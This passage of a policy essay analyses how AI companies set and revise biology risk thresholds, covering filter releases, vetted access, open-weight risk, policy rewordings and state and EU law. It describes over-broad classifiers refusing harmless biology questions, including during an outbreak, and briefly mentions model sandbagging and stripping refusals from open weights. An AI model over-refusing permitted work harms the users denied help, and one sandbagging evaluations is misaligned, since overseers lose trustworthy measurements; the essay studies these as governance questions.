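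The VCT covers practical problems with known methods, which makes it relevant to the High and CB-1 thresholds. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly assumed that their leading models provide that kind of help. The open question is now about novel weapons and expert users, which the VCT, a troubleshooting test, was not designed to assess. A sudden fall in a new model's VCT score would be more informative than another rise, because it might be a reason to check for refusals or sandbagging.

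### What the filters cost

Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with new classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a precise filter takes time to build, and that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing the model with a crude filter let programmers and other users have it while biologists waited.

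The blocks affected many people besides biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and one user complained that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". US health researchers reportedly also ran into trouble during a hantavirus outbreak. Blocking harmless requests is especially harmful during an outbreak, because the people with the most urgent questions about the virus are mostly trying to stop it.

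Anthropic also suffered commercially. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. Some of those interruptions were over cybersecurity rather than biology.

On August 7, 2026, about two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic loosened the model's biology filters. It rewrote the rules for what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still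 not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Axios reported an 85% fall in September as well, when Fable 5.1 came out. This was most likely the August cut reported again, not a second one. Help Net Security reported that biology blocks fell by about another 40% in November, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 started with the same block rate as the August update and users asked similar questions, about 15 of every 100 requests that the original filter blocked were still blocked after August, and about nine after November.

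These figures do not show whether the filter blocks less because it has become better at recognising harmless questions or because it has become more lenient with all questions. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and it described Fable 5.2's safeguards as no weaker than those of 5.1. However, it did not give the share of harmful requests that get through, before or after the change. Publishing that share might help attackers a little, but without it outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better recognition of harmless questions.

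Anthropic's August cut removed five sixths of its blocks after two months, and the company still considered the model safe. This suggests that most of the blocks had been stopping ordinary questions unnecessarily, as Anthropic had expected. Whether the broad block was the right choice depends on the alternative. Biologists and patients lost two months of access to a better model if the alternative was releasing Fable 5 with only the ASL-3 filters, but they lost nothing if it was holding the model back.

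The second comparison is fairer for a company that won't release without strong biology safeguards. It stops being fair if the crude filter stays in place so long that the company could have built a better one. Two months is a reasonable wait, but professional researchers waited longer because the August update still blocked them.

### Access for vetted scientists

In biology, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can make the same request, and a filter based only on the request cannot distinguish them. Anthropic admitted in its misuse report that it could not always tell legitimate work from weapons work. According to The Indian Express, it blocked the activity anyway. Checking who the user is can resolve some of these cases, so companies have begun to give approved scientists versions of their models with fewer restrictions.

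In June 2025, a month before it first treated a model as High, OpenAI described a plan to give vetted institutions access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic announced its own plan with Fable 5 a year later. Selected researchers would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company had set up a biology programme in partnership with the US government by September 2026. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards for biology. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

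Removing only the safeguards that block a user's work is a good design. A biologist who has passed the checks does not need help with hacking, and someone who steals the biologist's account gains one dangerous ability instead of two.

Vetting is hardest on people without a recognised institution behind them, and it does little against insiders, who have genuine credentials. Companies therefore rely on monitoring after approval. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default for this purpose. It is also developing a system that runs the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which matters to drug companies that don't want their unpublished research on someone else's servers.

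A laboratory that builds its work around a restricted model can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. When the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic had to make the model unavailable. It later restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

Anthropic blocked professional biology in June and had its access programme in place by September, so for up to three months legitimate researchers had neither the open model nor a way to apply for it. Some of this delay was avoidable, because OpenAI had predicted in June 2025 that models would soon need such restrictions, and a programme for checking scientists' credentials doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Companies that prepare filters in advance could prepare the exemptions at the same time.

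### Open-weight models

Almost everything in this history depended on the company running the model on its own computers. Anthropic could block nearly all of biology on the first day, allow most of it again in August, and make exceptions for approved scientists. It could also have tightened the filter if a later test had looked worse. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

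Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its developer has to test what the model could do after someone has deliberately made it more dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology, as an attacker might, and found that the copy was still weaker than o3 and below the High threshold. This finding holds only for the training methods of the time, and the weights will still be available when better methods arrive.

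Reflection's trial of Beam, described earlier, instead compared the model with Kimi K3, which people could already use. If a more helpful model is permanently available online, releasing a less helpful one adds little to what an attacker can do. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but developers who use it accept the existing model as a baseline whether or not anyone tested it properly. If every developer reasons this way, the company that was least careful with the last release sets the standard for the next one. A fixed baseline would avoid this.

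Shanghai AI Lab left biology out of its February 2026 update, so there is much less public evidence on biology for open-weight models than for closed ones. Yet a mistake with an open model is harder to correct.

The cost formula from the previous section can be used to estimate how much that should matter. With the nine-to-one ratio of harms used there, the trigger for a closed model was a 10% probability of danger. Suppose the company would notice its mistake and fix it after three months, while an open model would stay in use for three years. If harm builds up steadily, the same mistake does 12 times as much damage with the open model, so the developer should hold back the weights at a probability of about 0.9%. In practice the gap is smaller, because an open model stops adding to the danger once someone else releases a better one.

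AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Nobody has established that the same lag holds in biology, but if it does, an open model with the abilities of Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. The filters on Fable 5 would still stop people from misusing Fable 5, but a determined person could use the open model instead.

A company can keep some control by offering a model only through its own service before publishing the weights. During that time, it can watch how people use the model, let outsiders test it and add filters where needed. A few months of this would catch some mistakes, but not dangers that depend on modifying the model, because only the company can modify it until the weights are public.

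## Whether thresholds should be fixed in advance

In most of the decisions of 2025 and 2026, a company saw its test results first and then judged what they meant. Critics want companies to write down beforehand which results would make them act. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case because the company began close to that position and publicly explained each move away from it.

### If-then commitments

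An if-then commitment is a company's promise to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability. Transformer credits the idea to METR, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the British government, among others. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that people who disagree about whether serious AI risks are close can still agree on what a company should do if they arrive, and that someone who thinks the danger is decades away gives up little by agreeing. When it was published, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) proposed six abilities that might warrant such commitments.

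The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, included some specific numbers. For example, a model would trigger the threshold for acting autonomously if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. But these numbers were not absolute, because Anthropic could decide that a test it had failed was too conservative.

A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with others it thought better. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one subject were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged, plausibly, that none of this had made its models much less safe. The replaced tasks are the most instructive lapse, because within a year the company preferred different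 tests from the ones it had named.

In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic dropped tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

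Anthropic had therefore dropped advance tests well before version 3.0 of February 2026. In that version, it said it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough. It stopped listing required protections for future levels of ability and withdrew its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did. It retained the commitment to keep ASL-3 protections on models at CB-1.

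### Anthropic's reasons for version 3

Anthropic explained the change in a post that lists the old policy's successes and failures. The main failure was that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Models had clearly come near some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether the models had crossed them.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

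This uncertainty mattered because Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and a company that is itself unsure makes a weak case. Governments had also moved slowly, and some protections Anthropic had in mind for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

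The ambiguity is real, but it is an odd reason for not naming tests, because scores are rarely ambiguous. The uncertainty comes from thresholds described in words, such as "significantly help", and version 3.0 kept those. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by choosing a number, though the choice would have been somewhat arbitrary. Its experience does show, however, that no available number would have persuaded outsiders that the danger had arrived.

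Anthropic's separate argument about competition is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. That is a reason not to promise to stop alone, but it has little bearing on whether a company should say in advance what result would lead it to install a filter, a step it can take even if others don't.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. A strict rule could therefore mislead the public about the risk.

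Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalled that one of the original aims was to make companies build protections faster. A company that has said a model is unsafe without certain protections will try hard to build them, because falling short would be embarrassing. On this view, the promise could be useful even if the company was able to break it.

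Others had understood the policy differently. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another cited Karnofsky's 2024 paper against him. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said Anthropic had abandoned commitments including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he concluded that "the central principle is trust" because Anthropic could change the new policy at any time.

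### Does an early line restrain a company?

The usual argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that people reason badly under pressure. When the results arrive, the company has an expensive finished model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs. Staff who want to release it will find reasons why a worrying result doesn't count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz therefore wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing is harmless.

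The record in biology gives this worry only limited support. In 2025, when the evidence was unclear, Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections, and Mowshowitz himself thinks the two companies have mostly made good decisions about what to release. But adding a filter is a fairly easy way to resolve a doubt. Motivated reasoning is a greater danger when the safe choice is to withhold the model, and no company faced that choice in the main biology decisions.

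The incentive problem Anthropic describes also exists without fixed thresholds. Severe consequences discourage a company from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, but a company with no threshold still wants to release its model and has more freedom to interpret the results. The better remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or to attach milder consequences to the first threshold and keep the severe ones for a later one, as the proposals for intermediate warning levels do.

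There is stronger evidence that early commitments help companies prepare. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop the classifiers that now screen for weapons content, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but it is more credible because it comes from a post explaining why the company was giving up much of the old approach.

Anthropic had described the ASL-3 protections in detail, so its engineers knew what to build. It switched them on for Claude Opus 4 without ever establishing that the model had crossed the biology threshold. The episode therefore supports naming the safeguards early more than it supports naming a score. Anthropic had already stopped naming tests in version 2.0 of its policy, and in version 3.0 it also stopped naming the safeguards for future levels. It found lists of controls "overly rigid", which may be right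 for dangers that nobody understands yet, but engineers can't start building from a requirement for a "strong argument".

### Can outsiders check it?

Outsiders can also check a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In November 2026, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the rate for Mythos 5.2 at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated fits to the data, 32 came out at 2 or more. Mowshowitz could use these figures to argue that Anthropic had no basis for ruling out a crossing. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

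On biology, Mowshowitz could only ask in the same post for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." He complained that the scores keep rising by modest amounts, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect the step that matters before it happened.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, but the company still reworded the threshold. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize." A number makes such changes easier to notice, but people can still argue about what the number counts.

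### Saturation, poor proxies and gaming

Biology tests go out of date quickly. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also left out a set of creative biology questions, which its work with experts had superseded, and a set of short computational tasks, because it had found problems with the tasks and their scoring. A policy written a year earlier that tied decisions to those tests would have needed rewriting.

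A defender of fixed thresholds can reply that the policy should include a procedure for replacing a test. When a benchmark saturates, the company could run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new threshold so that each model stays on the same side as before. This works when the two tests measure similar skills, but it works badly when the company replaces a quiz with an exercise for teams of experts, because very few models will have results on both.

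The most serious objection is that a fixed list of tests can leave out important evidence. The best evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 came from the crop-defence exercise, in which two pairs without a plant specialist beat all three pairs that had one. That exercise was not among the biology tests in the April report. If Anthropic had promised in April to decide on its existing tests alone, it would have had to ignore the exercise's results in June.

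This is a good argument against treating a list of tests as complete, but a much weaker one against treating it as a minimum. A company can promise to act if a model exceeds a specified score on a named test, and still act on anything else that worries it.

The remaining worry is that a company could game a fixed threshold. If its model must stay below 60%, the company can choose a favorable scoring rule. On the biological engineering questions, Opus 4 would have scored below 60% by its average answer and above 60% by its best. The company could also spend less on elicitation, or train the model in ways that lower one score but leave related abilities intact. Fixing the scoring rule and testing budget along with the threshold would prevent the company from changing how it scores or cutting elicitation, and an outside tester could run the test. A threshold stated in words is no harder to game,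 and the gaming is harder to spot.

### The change to CB-2

Anthropic's May 26, 2026 change to CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, is the clearest case of a company rewording a biology threshold as its models approached it.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
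| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain and use a weapon | The model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that the team can do the whole job |
| How much harm | Potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

A model now has to give more help to meet the threshold, but the weapon it helps with can be less destructive. The first change makes the threshold stricter and the second makes it looser, so whether it is stricter overall depends on the model. A model that replaces a top specialist on a COVID-sized threat would meet only the new wording, while one that speeds up a team of experts working on something far worse, without replacing any of them, would meet only the old.

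Anthropic had signalled the change in the Mythos Preview report. It conceded that on "a very literal reading" the model, like many others, already gave significant help to the relevant people by making them more productive in general. Anthropic said it had meant something larger, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text.

There is a good case that this was a correction. A threshold that many models have already met, with no consequences, no longer separates one model from another. Anthropic also explained its interpretation before it changed the wording. It pointed out that an earlier version of the policy had described something similar, a team of junior biologists performing almost like a state weapons programme, so the idea of replacing top experts predates May.

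The case that Anthropic moved the threshold rests on Mythos 5, which it released on June 9, two weeks after the new wording took effect. Anthropic probably had some of the model's test results when the wording took effect. In its report on the model, Anthropic expected it to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success." It is hard to read that as less than significant help. If so, Mythos 5 met the old threshold if those weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, but Anthropic did not say whether they could. Under the new wording, the model did not meet the threshold because it did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

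The August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, states that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thought that replacing scarce expertise was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic would now look only at that route. The new wording leaves out the danger that a model could let an existing team of specialists work much faster.

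On balance, the change both corrected a sentence that did not express what Anthropic meant and moved the threshold in the respect that mattered most for its next model. The practical effect was small. Crossing CB-2 would have obliged Anthropic to extend its protections to more uses, which it did for Fable 5 anyway, and to advise governments on the threat. The harm was mainly to trust, since an outsider cannot tell an honest correction from a convenient one when it comes two weeks before a release.

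Anthropic has used numbers for CB-2, which partly answers Mowshowitz's question. More than a dozen experts graded Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 ability. No expert gave a 4, and the median grade was 2.

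Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, so at most two on the panel can have given it a 4. By the April standard, the panel's grades would not have raised concern about a model that Anthropic itself placed near the border. The threshold was useful as one signal but would have been misleading on its own. It also did not commit Anthropic to any action, and it applied to experts' grades rather than to the team exercise that Anthropic relied on for its November decision about Mythos 5.2.

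### Fixing the acceptable risk instead of the test

Some proposals would fix only part of the decision in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), distinguish a capability threshold from a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might promise that its model will not raise the annual probability of a certain kind of disaster by more than a stated amount. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably enough.

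Fixing the tolerable level of risk in advance is sensible because the number of deaths a society will tolerate does not change when a test saturates or a new benchmark comes out. A fixed risk level would also have given outsiders a way to judge the CB-2 change. They could have asked whether the new wording allowed more risk than the old one, and Anthropic would have had to answer in the same units.

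The weakness of a threshold fixed in advance is that whether a model exceeds it depends on which risk estimate is used. Suppose the limit were a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In Righetti's AI scenario, the probability rises by 0.85 points, well over the limit. His reviewers' median estimates imply a rise of 0.5 points, exactly at the limit. A company that wanted to release the model could choose the lower estimate and defend it in good faith.

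A risk threshold therefore can't replace a cutoff on test results. It is most useful for explaining why a cutoff was set where it was, which Anthropic didn't do for its "five times" figure.

### Predictions before each test

A company could also leave its general policy flexible but write down, before it tests each model, what results it expects and which would change its decision. It would give this document to an outside body and publish it with the results. The aim would be to stop the company from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards, which is also why medical researchers register trials in advance.

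In the crop exercise, two of the three generalist pairs could easily have beaten every specialist pair by luck, but all three would do so by chance only one time in 20. If Anthropic had considered this beforehand, it might have written that two pairs would prompt further tests and three would count as strong evidence for CB-2, or it might have recruited more pairs. Either would have been more convincing than interpreting the result after seeing it.

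Registering predictions over several releases would also let outsiders see whether a company consistently underestimates its models, which they couldn't tell from a single release. If it repeatedly predicted small gains and got large ones, they could give less weight to its next assurance.

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, so its staff may know roughly how the final version will do before it is finished. The predictions would have to come before the first of those tests. They would also have to include what the company will do, because a forecast alone would not commit it to any action.

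### A procedure for changing lines

If some thresholds have to change, a company can at least decide in advance how it will change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records what changed, which makes changes easy to find. The account of CB-2 above relies on those records. But the procedure sets no minimum notice period, so a new threshold can take effect on the day it is published.

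Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because people who can never relax a rule will avoid writing strict ones. He wants this to be much harder, especially when a release is pending, and he wants companies to accept some real loss before they change a rule they now think is mistaken.

A notice period would be a simple way to make rules harder to change. With 60 days' notice from May 26, the new CB-2 wording would have taken effect on July 25, and Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old wording. The company might object that this would force it to apply wording it knew to be wrong. It could address this by judging the next model under both wordings and explaining any difference. This would add a few pages to a long report and show readers whether the change had altered the outcome. Companies should be free to tighten a rule immediately, since delaying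 a stricter rule protects nobody.

### A limit tied to one measure

The argument over fixed numbers returned on a larger scale on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

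OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity is better. It can be measured on any subject without a panel of experts or an answer key.

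Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction.

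Kaplan's objections are especially strong for biology. Virology is a tiny share of all text, so a model could become much better or worse at it while its overall perplexity hardly changed. A general limit might delay dangerous biological abilities, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model had them.

OpenAI's proposal addresses the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its unilateral promises. If every leading company accepts the same limit, none falls behind by stopping there, but each needs a way to check that the others comply. A crude measure that rivals can verify may be better for that purpose than a careful judgement that they cannot. This advantage largely disappears for a decision about one company's biology filters, which needs no agreement with competitors.

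### What a 2024 rule would have done

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments several years ago and apply the measures they would have promised then. The difficulty is that people would choose those past promises knowing today's results, but the exercise is still useful for testing the case for setting thresholds early. A natural rule for biology would have been to add stronger safeguards once a model beat human experts on the VCT. SecureBio published the test only in April 2025, so a company adopting the rule in 2024 would have needed early access to it.

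The rule would have applied on different dates depending on what "beat" meant. For each definition, the table compares the release date of a model that met it with July 2025, when OpenAI first applied its full High safeguards.

| Definition of beating the experts | Model | Release | Compared with July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outscores the median virologist | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 months earlier |
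| Outscores 89% of virologists | o1 | December 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| Matches the best of five teams | o3 | April 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| Outscores every virologist tested | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 9 months later |

Four reasonable readings of one short rule give dates almost two years apart. Whoever wrote the rule would have needed to specify the comparison exactly, with little reason in 2024 to expect the choice to matter so much. Forecasters surveyed in 2025 thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. Someone who shared that view might have chosen the median as a cautious early warning, then found that a model already on sale had passed it.

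Acting in 2024 would probably have prevented little harm. Active Site's novices had models stronger than GPT-4o and still did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than novices without them. The filters would mostly have stopped students and biologists with harmless questions.

The rule was still reasonable, because a company deciding in 2024 or early 2025 could not have known the trial's results, which came out in February 2026. In the 2025 survey, the median expert estimated that the annual risk of a major epidemic would rise fivefold if a model matched the best team. With that much uncertainty, a narrow filter was worth its modest drawbacks. Withholding GPT-4o or o1 altogether would have been a serious mistake, and a company that had promised to do so would very likely have broken the promise.

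The rule looks right today if the response it required was to start building filters and access checks for scientists, but wrong if the response was to stop. With fourteen months of preparation, Anthropic might have had a precise filter ready for Fable 5 instead of one that blocked nearly all of biology, and biologists might have been able to apply for access on the first day.

The rule would also have worked only once, because after one model passes the experts, every later model does too. In June 2026 Anthropic still listed the expert baseline as the threshold for notable ability on the VCT, although Mythos 5 and the weaker Opus 4.8 both scored more than twice as high. By then Anthropic had to decide whether its model could replace a world-class specialist, and a threshold based on beating virologists at troubleshooting questions could not help with that. A company that adopted the rule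 in 2024 would have needed to write a new one as soon as a model passed the first threshold, while the next danger was still far enough away for people to agree on what to do about it.

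## What the law requires and who can check a company's judgement

The main laws and international commitments on advanced AI let each company set its own biology threshold. They differ in how specific the threshold has to be and in what happens if the company ignores it.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Biology threshold | If scores jump between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary pledge from 2024 | Company sets its own | No duty tied to scores |
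| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Company sets its own and risks a fine for breaking its policy | No duty tied to scores, but every new model needs a published report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | Company sets its own, in measurable terms | Can trigger outside testing or an updated report |

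### The Seoul commitments and the state laws

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate protection, "would be deemed intolerable". Anterola and colleagues report that all the leading developers have adopted these commitments. But the commitments include no penalty for breaking them. METR, which Anterola and colleagues cite, found no capability threshold in three of twelve published policies.

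SB 53 made a similar duty legally binding in California. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law as reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, requires these large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic risk.

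The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way to cause such harm is to give expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. The 50-person figure is the closest the law comes to a numerical threshold for biology, but it measures harm, not what a model can do. It is also far below the COVID-sized harm in Anthropic's CB-2.

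The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exception by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same answers. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 would not help it, but a comparison with the internet might.

Under SB 53, a rise in benchmark scores does not by itself create a duty. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, whether the VCT score rose or fell. The developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification. If better tools made a model already on sale much more useful in biology, the law would require a new test only if the company's own framework did.

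A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore reword a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change afterwards.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For the smallest of the large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine gives companies a reason to write vague policies. If a company promises a filter at a VCT score of 60%, anyone can see whether it kept the promise, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to act on "significant help".

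New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of this wording. It requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail". Penalties for violations, including a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", can reach $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The larger difference may be the regulator, because amendments signed in March give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that power to demand more specific thresholds, but nobody can test this before 2027.

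Neither state requires an outsider to test a model for biological risk. Companies must describe how they use outside testers and report how far those testers were involved, but they may lawfully report no involvement. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The audits would have checked whether a company followed its own policy, not whether its thresholds were appropriate. Legislators dropped them, though the bill's author, Scott Wiener, has predicted that they could return (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). California has accepted the principle of outside audits for a different risk: in September 2026 it adopted independent child-safety audits for chatbot operators, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*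 reports.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can demonstrate compliance by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as a risk that every signatory must assess. For each such risk, the company must define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities".

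At least one tier has to be above the level the model has reached, so when a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to write another. This addresses a weakness of the hypothetical 2024 rule, which would have worked only once. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Those estimates should help with lead time.

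CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define these tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. This protection is limited, because a company can revise its framework as long as it records how and why. The Code requires a company to have its framework in place two weeks before a model goes on sale, but it isn't clear that this applies to revisions. Even if it does, two weeks is short, and Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 before Mythos 5 would only just have met that deadline.

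The Code also leaves "measurable" undefined, so a company could argue that an expert panel's judgement of "significant help" qualifies. It is more demanding about the safety margin, which has to allow for improvements after testing, poor elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose earlier forecasts were too low would need a larger margin next time.

Benchmark gains have a direct legal effect in one part of the Code. Signatories must normally arrange independent outside testing before release. They can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already completed the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that bring no material increase in risk.

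If OpenAI had wanted to use GPT-6 Astra as the reference for GPT-6.2 Astra, the rise in either the VCT or the HPCT score would have been enough to put the exemption in doubt, even though two of SecureBio's scores fell. OpenAI could have argued that the three-point VCT gain was negligible or made no difference to the risk. But under the Code, companies are to leave a wide margin for measurement error, so uncertainty about whether a small gain is real counts in favour of outside testing.

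Every new model needs a full assessment unless it is exempt, however its scores compare. After release, the company must update its report if a material change in the model's ability undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

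These reports would address many of the complaints about unexplained decisions. A company has to state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification for release, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted to know about CB-2. It also has to explain how it scored each test and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. So biologists and other outside experts may not know what result would have stopped a release, even if the regulator does.

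### What outside testers can see

SecureBio is a private organisation that tests models by agreement with their developers. It chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra. It had the model for 15 working days before delivering its final report on November 13, 2026, four days before the release. The EU Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. SecureBio already had its benchmarks, which saves some of that time, but the updated versions arrived only a week before the final report was due.

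Britain's AISI also tests some models before release, including Mythos 5.2. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. None of the rules in the table gives either body the right to test a model or stop its release.

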